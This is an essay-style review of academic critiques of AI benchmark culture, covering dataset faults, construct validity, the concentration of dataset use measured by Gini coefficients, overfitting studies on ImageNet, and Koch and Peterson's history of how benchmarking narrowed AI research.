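# Jacob G. Foster's collaborators and the critique of benchmark culture in AI

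## What benchmarks are, and the first critiques of 2020 and 2021

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a dataset and scoring method that a community of researchers has adopted to compare models. Benchmark culture is the habit of treating top benchmark scores as the main sign of scientific progress. Between 2020 and 2024, a small, overlapping group of authors argued that this habit misleads the field about what its systems can do. The sociologist Jacob G. Foster co-wrote only one of the group's papers, a 2021 count of the datasets that researchers use. The argument began with two papers that he did not write.

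Suppose a team wants a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. That problem is the task. The team collects 10,000 photographs of mushrooms and asks experts to label each one edible or poisonous. The labelled photographs are the dataset. The team trains its models on 9,000 of them and keeps the other 1,000 as a test set, so that a model cannot score well by memorising answers. The metric is a single number that summarises the results on the test set, here the share of correct answers. If the best model so far gets 950 right, its 95% is the state of the art (SOTA) until another model beats it. The dataset and metric become a benchmark when other teams use them to compare their own methods. The 95% doesn't show whether the 50 mistakes were edible mushrooms classified as poisonous, which would waste food, or poisonous ones classified as edible, which could poison someone.

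*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms in this way. It followed a survey by the same five people, Paullada, Raji, Bender, Denton and Hanna, titled *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), which the journal *Patterns* published in 2021. At the time, Paullada and Bender worked in the linguistics department of the University of Washington, Denton and Hanna at Google Research, and Raji at the Mozilla Foundation. Denton and Hanna then worked with Bernard Koch and Foster on the count of dataset use.

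Both papers use a distinction from David Schlangen, who works on language processing. A task is defined in words ("decide whether this mushroom is safe to eat") and, in practice, by the examples and answers in the dataset. Most of the papers' criticisms concern mismatches between these two definitions.

### Faults in the datasets

The survey by Paullada and colleagues covers critical work on datasets for computer vision and language processing, including studies of who and what the datasets contain. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that prominent collections of faces included few people with darker skin. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the leading test of object recognition. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found in 2019 that it held millions of pictures of people under offensive labels, including racial slurs, and its maintainers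 then removed a large part of it.

A second group of studies examines more directly what a score means. These studies look for shortcuts, which are rules that yield right answers in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers find them by removing information that the task requires. In natural language inference, for instance, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Several teams trained models on incomplete inputs, from which a person could do little better than guess, and the models still did well because the people who wrote and labelled the examples had accidentally left clues in them. Other researchers scrambled the words in reading-comprehension tests, and models could still find the right answers. These experiments are the best evidence in the survey because they show directly that a model can score well without using the skill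 the test is meant to measure.

Shortcuts can also make a task seem credible when it makes no sense. Some researchers have tried to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces, and one model scored well enough to make the question look answerable. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examined that model in 2018, they found that it picked up stereotyped choices of grooming and self-presentation.

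Labels are another weak point, because they record human judgements that many researchers treat as facts. ImageNet allows one label per picture. Its makers mostly asked online workers whether a particular object was present, so the official answer for a crowded photograph may be something in the background. Poor documentation makes such choices hard to trace. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the published description of the old one, even using images from the same period, but the new dataset had different statistical properties. Much of the difference came from how many workers had to agree before a label counted.

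The complaints about consent and reuse are separate from those about accuracy, because a dataset can violate people's privacy and still be an accurate test. The survey's clearest case is DukeMTMC, video footage recorded by eight cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014 without the consent of the people filmed. The university's researchers had shared it openly. It was taken down in June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*, but copies and derivatives kept circulating, and other researchers kept publishing work that used them. An older example is a set of diabetes records that the US National Institutes of Health collected from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community in Arizona. Machine learning researchers have used those records thousands of times as a practice problem, mostly with no interest in diabetes.

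The paper is a survey of criticism, so it shows that each of these faults exists but does not estimate how common any of them is. Paullada and colleagues were also sceptical of repairs. One team rearranged a dataset of questions about pictures to remove its shortcuts, but researchers later found that randomly generated answers did well on the new version. Paullada and colleagues feared a game of "dataset whack-a-mole" and recommended smaller, more expensive datasets, made with scholars who know the subject. They hoped that this would also make research less reliant on scale. In the following years, leading developers instead trained on far more data.

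### The case against "general" benchmarks

The 2021 paper takes its title from a 1974 *Sesame Street* picture book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms, which include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, follow no plan, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues saw the same mistake in benchmarks that their makers or users present as tests of "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They did not object to tests of narrow, practical tasks such as speech recognition, whose format DARPA-funded researchers had developed in the 1980s. They discussed only claims to general skill within one area, such as vision or language, and left out artificial general intelligence.

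Their main concept is construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test measures what its users want to measure. The mushroom test may have good construct validity for telling apart the species in its photographs, but it would have very little as a test of botanical knowledge. Raji and colleagues applied this standard to ImageNet and to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English-language tasks from 2018, and found three faults.

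One criticism is that the choice of tasks is arbitrary. ImageNet's makers took their categories almost entirely from WordNet, a database of English words built by others for other purposes, so the labels range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas and received 30 proposals. They first cut the list on practical grounds, dropping tasks with licensing trouble, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. The remaining tasks included two on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. The selection did not systematically cover negation or pragmatics (what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words). Raji and colleagues would have expected a true test of general ability to start from a theory of that ability.

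They also raise a more basic problem than how GLUE's tasks were selected. Understanding a sentence takes knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to another, and knowledge of the world, which has no boundary. GLUE mixes the two. Better selection could improve its coverage of linguistic knowledge, but no list of questions could cover all knowledge of the world.

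The next fault is the loss of context. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and more than 60% from a handful of Western countries. China and India supplied about 1% each. A study of image searches found that Hindi queries would have produced very different pictures, even for words like "wedding" and "spice". In GLUE, "language" means English. The objection is to labels such as "general", which let a dataset's makers leave its limits unstated, rather than to datasets that cover only one country or language.

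The last fault is how the community uses the tests. Researchers compete for small gains on a leaderboard, and companies then quote the results as if they described a product. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and called this a milestone "toward general AI". Baidu had earlier cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. Averaging scores across tasks makes the problem worse, because the same score can mean different things on different tasks. As the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff noted in 2012, 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, while someone about to eat a mushroom might want 99%.

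Raji and colleagues proposed to keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities by other methods:

- Test suites, whose authors write items to cover each kind of case, where an ordinary test set just reflects whatever was frequent in the source data.
- Audits, which compare results across groups of people. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial face analysis found the most errors for women with darker skin, a pattern that the overall average had hidden.
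- Adversarial tests, which search for pairs of nearly identical examples where the system gets one right and the other wrong.
- Error analysis, in which researchers go through the mistakes and look for patterns. Translation systems often fail on negation, for example, and the usual metrics barely register it.
- Ablation, the removal of one component at a time to see what each contributes.

Few of these methods produce a ranking. Raji and colleagues count that as a strength, and recall that the original benchmarks were marks on buildings from which surveyors measured heights to map the terrain, not to compete with each other. Still, the paper offers less to someone who has to choose between two systems and needs some way to compare them.

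### Do scores track general ability?

Raji and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no finite dataset can certify general ability. This follows from the open-endedness of the world, and no experimental result could overturn it. The second, in the paper's conclusion, is that "current methods of benchmarking do not offer meaningful measures of general capabilities". This claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first. An opinion poll of a thousand people can measure public opinion even though it leaves out nearly the whole electorate. But polls work because pollsters draw their samples more or less at random. GLUE's tasks were not chosen that way, and whether a haphazard set of tasks is informative is an empirical question.

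A recent language model's rank on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its rank on another, which would not be the case if each benchmark measured little beyond its own arbitrary contents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single ability number and found that it predicted scores well across dozens of benchmarks, with some exceptions for specialised models.

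A harder test is to predict scores on a benchmark that was not used in the estimate. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that benchmark scores carry no general information.

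It is less clear what the common element is. Epoch AI itself cautions that newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the models span enough years. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Controlling for date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be zero. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied an older leaderboard and concluded that its dominant factor was probably a proxy for model size. The factor still reflects real differences, since later and larger models are more capable, but the correlations overstate how useful benchmarks are for choosing between two similar models from the same month.

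The agreement could also arise because the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models, and treats this partly as a defect of current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing. The factor's share depends considerably on the sample. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models, while Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half on a wider set.

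The Epoch analysis offers two possible explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark data would look almost the same in either world. A faint second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well at work with software tools and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, points slightly towards the contingent one. In that world, a high average would reflect how much a developer had invested, and would be a weaker guide to tasks that nobody had trained for. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the separate problem that scores do not form a scale with equal steps. Ten more points may be a large or small advance in ability, even if the scores rank the models correctly.

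Work on problems without known answers can rule out a flaw that correlations between tests cannot, one that all the tests share, such as answers leaking into the training data. By late 2026 there was a lot of this work. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), describes how Carter Church, an engineer who knew very little about codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that AI had solved most of them since mid-September. Part of the reason, as Church pointed out, is that few people had tried, because historians have more pressing problems.

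Forecasting is a cleaner case, because the answers do not exist yet when contestants make their predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a Cup open to people and programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. In a separate Metaculus comparison, ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every bot. Many of the leading forecasters are specialised systems, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models only about six months behind them.

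In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that it was one of dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI systems, or by people with heavy help from them. Judging such successes requires knowing how many problems were attempted, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives that figure for OpenAI's October release. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them (about 9%), some of them partial.

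No one could have produced these results with a model that had only memorised test questions or learned their accidental clues, so the rise in scores reflected a real and broad gain in ability. The second claim of Raji and colleagues is therefore too strong for the language models of 2026, whose results on a varied set of benchmarks do roughly measure general ability. The claim may well have been right about ImageNet and GLUE, since the later evidence comes from other tests and much more versatile models. The new evidence also comes from work whose results can be checked. A deciphered letter reads as sensible French, a forecast comes true or fails, and a program can check a proof. The benchmarks and these successes are much weaker evidence of ability in work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

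## Counting which datasets researchers use: Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021

Paullada and colleagues listed faults in well-known datasets but could not say how much research depended on any one of them. A flawed dataset does more harm when more researchers rely on it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured that reliance across machine learning. Koch and Foster were then sociologists at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

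### How the count worked

The data came from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook AI Research. Anyone could add a task, a dataset or a result, and software searched for other papers that mentioned the same dataset. On 16 June 2021 Koch and colleagues downloaded the whole collection, which linked 4,384 datasets to 60,647 papers. Many links were doubtful, because a paper could count as using a dataset that it had only named several times. The team therefore kept a link only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. They also dropped datasets that only their makers had used.

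The website arranged tasks in a hierarchy. Image generation, for example, had subtasks such as filling in the missing part of a picture. To avoid counting the same work twice, the team studied only the parent tasks, and only the 133 that had more than the median of 34 papers. The last of its three analyses covered the whole collection without dividing it by task.

| Question | Datasets | Uses | Papers |
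|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is each task's research on a few datasets? | 2,063 | 49,008 | 26,691 |
| How often do researchers adopt datasets made for other tasks? | 960 | 33,034 | 20,747 |
| Which institutions made the datasets? | 1,933 | 43,140 | 26,535 |

A paper that tests a model on three datasets counts as three uses. Koch (2023), a later summary in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, gives 43,140 as the number of papers, but it is the number of uses. The adoption analysis is the smallest because the team could establish a dataset's original task only when a paper had introduced the dataset.

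To measure concentration, Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if one dataset gets nearly all the use. For n datasets with x₁, x₂, … xₙ uses, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

This is the average gap in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. The average gap includes the comparison of each dataset with itself, which is always zero and lowers the result when there are few datasets. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias. The team also left out any task or year with fewer than ten papers.

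Suppose researchers on some task use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. Of the six pairs of datasets, three have a gap of 60 and three have a gap of zero. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 360. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, which gives 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60, the same value as the median task in 2020. For comparison, the income Gini that the paper quotes is 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data.

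### What the count found

Dataset use became more concentrated from 2015 to 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.113 over that period, using a statistical model that controlled for the size and age of each task and for lasting differences between tasks.

Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for 57.8% of dataset use in the median task. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the distinct datasets specifically for that task, so a shortage of purpose-made datasets does not explain the borrowing. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used datasets developed for the task, and only one of the most popular datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was developed for it.

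Koch offered a social explanation in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*. A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but need a result on a familiar one to be taken seriously. Adopting a dataset from another task can also be sensible. Photographs collected for object recognition may suit a program that generates photographs, and researchers often add new labels to an old dataset before reusing it. The Papers With Code records do not separate these adaptations from datasets that researchers import unchanged, so the 57.8% is not a rate of misuse.

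Language processing was unusual in more than its low rate of adoption. In the median language task, researchers had created 76.0% of the datasets themselves, and the coefficients of the main model imply that concentration hardly rose. Koch and colleagues suggested that language communities might be more self-sufficient because they were larger, or because text was easier to collect and label. The explanation based on size has little support, because the correlations between a language task's size and its rates of adoption and creation were weak and statistically insignificant. The slower rise in concentration lost statistical significance when the team included all 269 parent tasks, but the difference in adoption remained.

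In the third analysis, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use. The team credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. When it also counted the doubtful links, nine institutions accounted for more than half, with Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft at the top. Koch told AIhub that most of the twelve were there because of only one or two datasets each. The institutional finding therefore largely reflects the concentration of use on a few datasets, and is little evidence of how many datasets elite institutions produce.

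Face recognition shows why the authors thought this mattered. Eight datasets made up 72.3% of dataset use in that field, according to Koch. Four of them received funding only from corporations, the US military or the Chinese government. Two of the eight, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, together made up 14.6% of use and contained the faces of people who had not consented. Their makers withdrew them, but with so little publicity that researchers went on using them long afterwards. Meanwhile, police forces were adopting face recognition, which contributed to wrongful arrests of Black men.

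Koch and colleagues feared that concentration would lead researchers to overfit their models to a few datasets, spread the biases in those datasets, and let a few institutions steer the field's research agenda. They measured none of these effects. Koch later described the scientific and ethical risks as "potential implications of low dataset diversity, not empirical findings", and in the paper they left evidence about the research agenda to others.

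Their main proposal was to fund less wealthy institutions to make good datasets. This addresses the finding about institutions better than the finding about adoption. Researchers were already making plenty of datasets that others ignored, and if researchers choose familiar ones for credibility, a larger supply will not change that. Koch's other suggestion, that authors should have to explain why a dataset suits their task, addresses the cause more directly.

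### A weakness in the measure

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes "increasing concentration on fewer and fewer datasets". A rising Gini coefficient does not establish that researchers are using fewer datasets, because it can also rise when they start to use more.

If a task has two datasets, each used 50 times, the Gini coefficient is 0. If eight new datasets then appear and are used once each, the corrected coefficient rises to about 0.81, even though the original two still have 50 uses each and ten datasets are now in use. The sum of the squared shares, economists' usual measure of market concentration, falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

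The real data include many such rarely used datasets. About 3,760 of the datasets on Papers With Code had fewer than five papers each, while eight, including ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST, had more than 500. The high rate of creation and low rate of use in the second analysis would also produce new datasets that hardly anyone adopts. Part of the 0.113 may therefore come from a growing number of neglected datasets, but the published results do not show how much.

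The paper's appendix contains several checks, but none solves this problem. One, on coverage, showed that Papers With Code held only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, but that those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly minor. Another added smaller tasks and subtasks, and concentration still rose, except in the very smallest tasks. The most relevant check replaced the Gini coefficient with Pielou evenness, which ecologists use to measure the mix of species in a habitat, and the trends were the same. But Pielou evenness compares the observed spread with the most even spread possible over all the datasets in use, so it has the same weakness. In the example above, it falls from 1 to 0.46, which again looks like a sharp rise in concentration.

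The count is strong evidence that research was very unevenly spread over datasets, and weaker evidence that researchers were converging on fewer and fewer of them. The team published its data and code, so anyone could settle whether they were converging by tracking the share of each task's dataset use that goes to its two or three most-used datasets.

### Did researchers overfit?

Researchers overfit to a benchmark when they adjust their models to the peculiarities of one test set, so that scores keep rising while performance on other examples does not. Heavy reuse makes this more likely, because each new team can see which adjustments raised earlier scores. By 2021, researchers had good evidence on whether this had happened with the most popular image benchmarks.

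In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They ran about a decade's worth of published models on both. Every model was less accurate on the new tests than on the originals, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

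The drop alone does not prove overfitting. Recht and colleagues divided it into three possible parts:

- Chance, because any sample of pictures may happen to be hard. With 10,000 pictures this could account for only about one point.
- Adaptation, the effect of years of tuning on the old test set.
- A difference between the two sets of pictures, if the new ones were harder on average despite the team's efforts to match them.

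Comparing many models helps separate the last two. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptation should have made their advantage shrink or disappear on new pictures, but the advantage grew. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models barely changed. The model ranked first on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the model ranked fourth came first, and AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both. The team also restored the original scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest of its candidate pictures. It concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation.

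This result addresses a narrow version of the fear of overfitting. In the AIhub interview, Koch used "overfitting" more broadly, to include relying on data that represent only a small part of the world. The remade ImageNet test could not detect that problem because its pictures came from the same source as the originals and would share most of their biases.

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, describes a more demanding test. Researchers at the institute built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size and number of classes but was otherwise as different as possible. People had carefully selected the pictures for ImageNet, whereas a program took ImageNot's pictures from the web according to their captions, errors included. The researchers then trained the well-known network designs of the ImageNet years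 on ImageNot from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from such experiments that rankings of methods carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not. On this view, a benchmark is a good way to compare two methods but a poor way to predict how well either will work elsewhere. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that ImageNet results show progress on image classification in general only under further assumptions, which need separate evidence. ImageNot provides evidence of that kind.

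Progress in image classification looks largely real, despite the fear that concentration on a few datasets had made it false. Thousands of researchers used the same few datasets for years, and the methods they selected also worked better on other data. But a ranking is not much help with face recognition. If every available system makes more errors on darker skin, a test may rank them correctly without showing a police force that even the best one has this problem. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks and defends only their record in driving research.

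Its defence also does not extend to current language models. These models train on huge collections of web text, so one may rank higher only because it trained on more text resembling the test. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models. That order was much more stable on ImageNet.

### The count since 2021

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 analysis, and it would now be difficult. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, although its data are still public, as Coursera notes. Microsoft Academic, the database that supplied the institutions, had closed at the end of 2021. Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, describes a revival of Papers With Code that began in May 2026, in which AI agents read the papers and compile the leaderboards (*How Hugging Face Inference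 Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, 2026). In its first weeks the new site covered only prominent papers with leading results, according to *Reviving Papers with Code*, which Rogge posted as nielz_r. A count based on that selection would exaggerate concentration, because it would miss the minor papers most likely to use obscure datasets. Like the old site, the new one will have a large company behind it, because Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Yildirim, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, 2026).

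Two narrower counts also show uneven use. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which also relies on Papers With Code, reports that the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%, so use was less uneven in language than in vision, but still far from even. In *LAND*, Cohen and Marcireau (2026) examined 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. The Gini coefficient of citations to these datasets rose gradually to its highest value, 0.65, in 2025. This is the closest thing to a recent update, but it covers one small field, and a paper can cite a dataset without using it. The number of neuromorphic datasets also grew very quickly after 2021, so the coefficient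 may have risen for the same reason as in the example of the eight new datasets.

The companies that build the leading models appear to spread their attention across many benchmarks rather than concentrate on a few. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer comparing two companies' models will often find that the companies reported different tests.

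This suggests that evaluation has fragmented, but it does not overturn the 2021 result. Koch and colleagues studied the datasets that researchers used in papers on one task at a time, while Baack and colleagues studied the tests that companies chose for their publicity, across all tasks. Companies have good reason to pick tests on which their models do well. Baack and colleagues also covered only one year, so their data cannot show a trend. The two findings are also compatible, since a few popular benchmarks and a long list of rarely shared ones would look fragmented but still produce a fairly high Gini coefficient.

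Baack and colleagues also found that, across the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the gap was wider, at 49.3% to 33.0%. Koch and colleagues had worried that the makers of popular datasets could shape what the field works on. That worry is more pressing now that companies write many of the tests they use to advertise their own models, but counting authors cannot show whether researchers change their plans as a result.

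## Koch and Peterson on how benchmarking narrowed AI research, 2024 to 2026

Koch and another sociologist, David Peterson, went beyond the 2021 count of dataset use to ask how test scores came to matter so much and whether they changed what researchers worked on. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), they argue that benchmarks turned AI from a quarrelsome field with little to show into a very productive one, then helped narrow it to a single approach, building ever-larger neural networks.

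Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, peers judge research slowly and without a central authority. Reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and other researchers then spend years using, citing or ignoring it, weighing its accuracy against its simplicity, cost, explanatory power and other values. Formal evaluation is centralised and relies on one or a few fixed measures. For example, peers can take years to judge a theory about how a bacterium behaves, but a drug based on that theory needs a clinical trial with a clear result.

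Most sciences use both formal and informal methods. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research is unusual because it came to rely mostly on benchmarking, a formal method, even for its basic questions. They call this an epistemic monoculture, a field organised around one approach and one standard of success. The term compares the field to a farm that grows a single crop.

### From rival schools to competitions

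The founders of AI in the 1950s disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy looked for it in logical reasoning and Marvin Minsky in the interaction of many simple parts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human problem-solving, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. Their computers could handle only toy problems, such as puzzles and virtual blocks, so no result could settle the argument.

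The main funder of AI research, the US military research agency DARPA, did not require benchmarks. From 1963 it gave a few elite universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions, and its managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers seemed. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from handwritten rules, but these failed on complex problems and the funding disappeared.

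In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team would write a program to transcribe recordings that were new to it. The program with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987. A rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University lost narrowly to BBN Technologies' hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from examples which sounds and words tend to follow each other. A year later, with five more teams in the contest, the statistical model won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Counting correct words was a crude measure because it didn't reflect how much each word mattered to the meaning, but within two years it had settled the decades-long debate between rule-based and statistical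 methods.

Similar contests spread to computer vision and information retrieval, and for about 25 years they coexisted with a variety of methods. While data and computing power were scarce, decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were all fairly competitive, so researchers could choose among them for reasons other than performance. Many papers included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it.

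The variety ended after the ImageNet contest of 2012, when AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was similar to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. But AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics processors, chips designed for video games, which let them use 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. From 2013 on, the number of papers on deep learning multiplied, while the number on other methods stagnated.

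### From one measure to one method

Koch and Peterson trace the narrowing to several causes that reinforced each other. A field that values accuracy above all else will favour whatever raises it most reliably. After 2012 that was scaling up neural networks, because other methods could not make as much use of graphics processors and huge datasets. Larger networks were harder to explain and used more electricity, but the usual benchmark tables listed only accuracy.

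Scaling also shifted resources to large companies. Google and Facebook had the data, the computers and a commercial use for the results, so they hired leading academics and built laboratories. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. These companies had little reason to gamble on other approaches. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computation at least guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

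Career incentives pushed researchers in the same direction. If they need a top score to publish, the easiest way to get one is to slightly improve the current best model. On this point, Koch and Peterson cite a study that Foster co-wrote, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015), which analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and tracked which chemicals researchers linked to each other. Innovative papers were more likely than conservative ones to have a high impact, but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of failing to publish.

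That finding makes the argument about careers plausible but also complicates it, because biomedical researchers play safe even without leaderboards, as a result of their field's heavy reliance on peer review and citation. To hold benchmarking responsible, Koch and Peterson would have to show that it makes researchers more cautious than peer review does, and they do not compare the two.

### How strong is the evidence?

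Koch and Peterson drew on archives, 45 interviews and a count of publications. The interviews are most useful for the history of the DARPA contests, because some were with officials who introduced the contests, though these officials may overrate them. For the count, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for terms associated with five approaches to AI. They then used LiteRate, a statistical method, to estimate how fast new papers appeared on each approach and to identify significant changes in that rate. Koch had developed LiteRate with Daniele Silvestro and Foster, and the three had used it to study the rise and decline of metal music.

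Koch and Peterson write that the other methods "effectively faded away after 2013", but they explain in a footnote that output on them stayed roughly constant and that they became less relevant because the field was growing so fast. The count therefore does not show that researchers abandoned these methods. If researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on older methods while deep learning grows from 500 papers a year to 9,000, the older methods' share falls from two thirds to one tenth, even if nobody stops working on them. This is still a kind of narrowing, since a field with much more money and many more people could have expanded all its approaches, but it mostly reflects what newcomers chose. The sample also leaves out statistics journals, where some of the work on older methods may have appeared.

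Other researchers have described a similar narrowing. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) calls it "unification" and dates its first wave to around 2015, when deep learning sidelined other methods. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2020 study of 110,000 AI papers, in which Klinger and colleagues found that topic diversity had stagnated and that companies' research was less diverse than universities'.

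The cause of the shift is harder to establish. Graphics processors and large datasets could have produced it without benchmarks, because a method that suddenly made far fewer errors than its rivals would have attracted researchers in any field. Koch and Peterson's own history supports this possibility, since benchmarks coexisted with several methods for 25 years and the change came with the new hardware and data. They count the hardware and data among the causes, so the open question is how much benchmarking added. It probably sped up the shift, because a public contest on shared pictures made AlexNet's lead very hard to dispute, while a slower debate might have kept its rivals respectable for longer.

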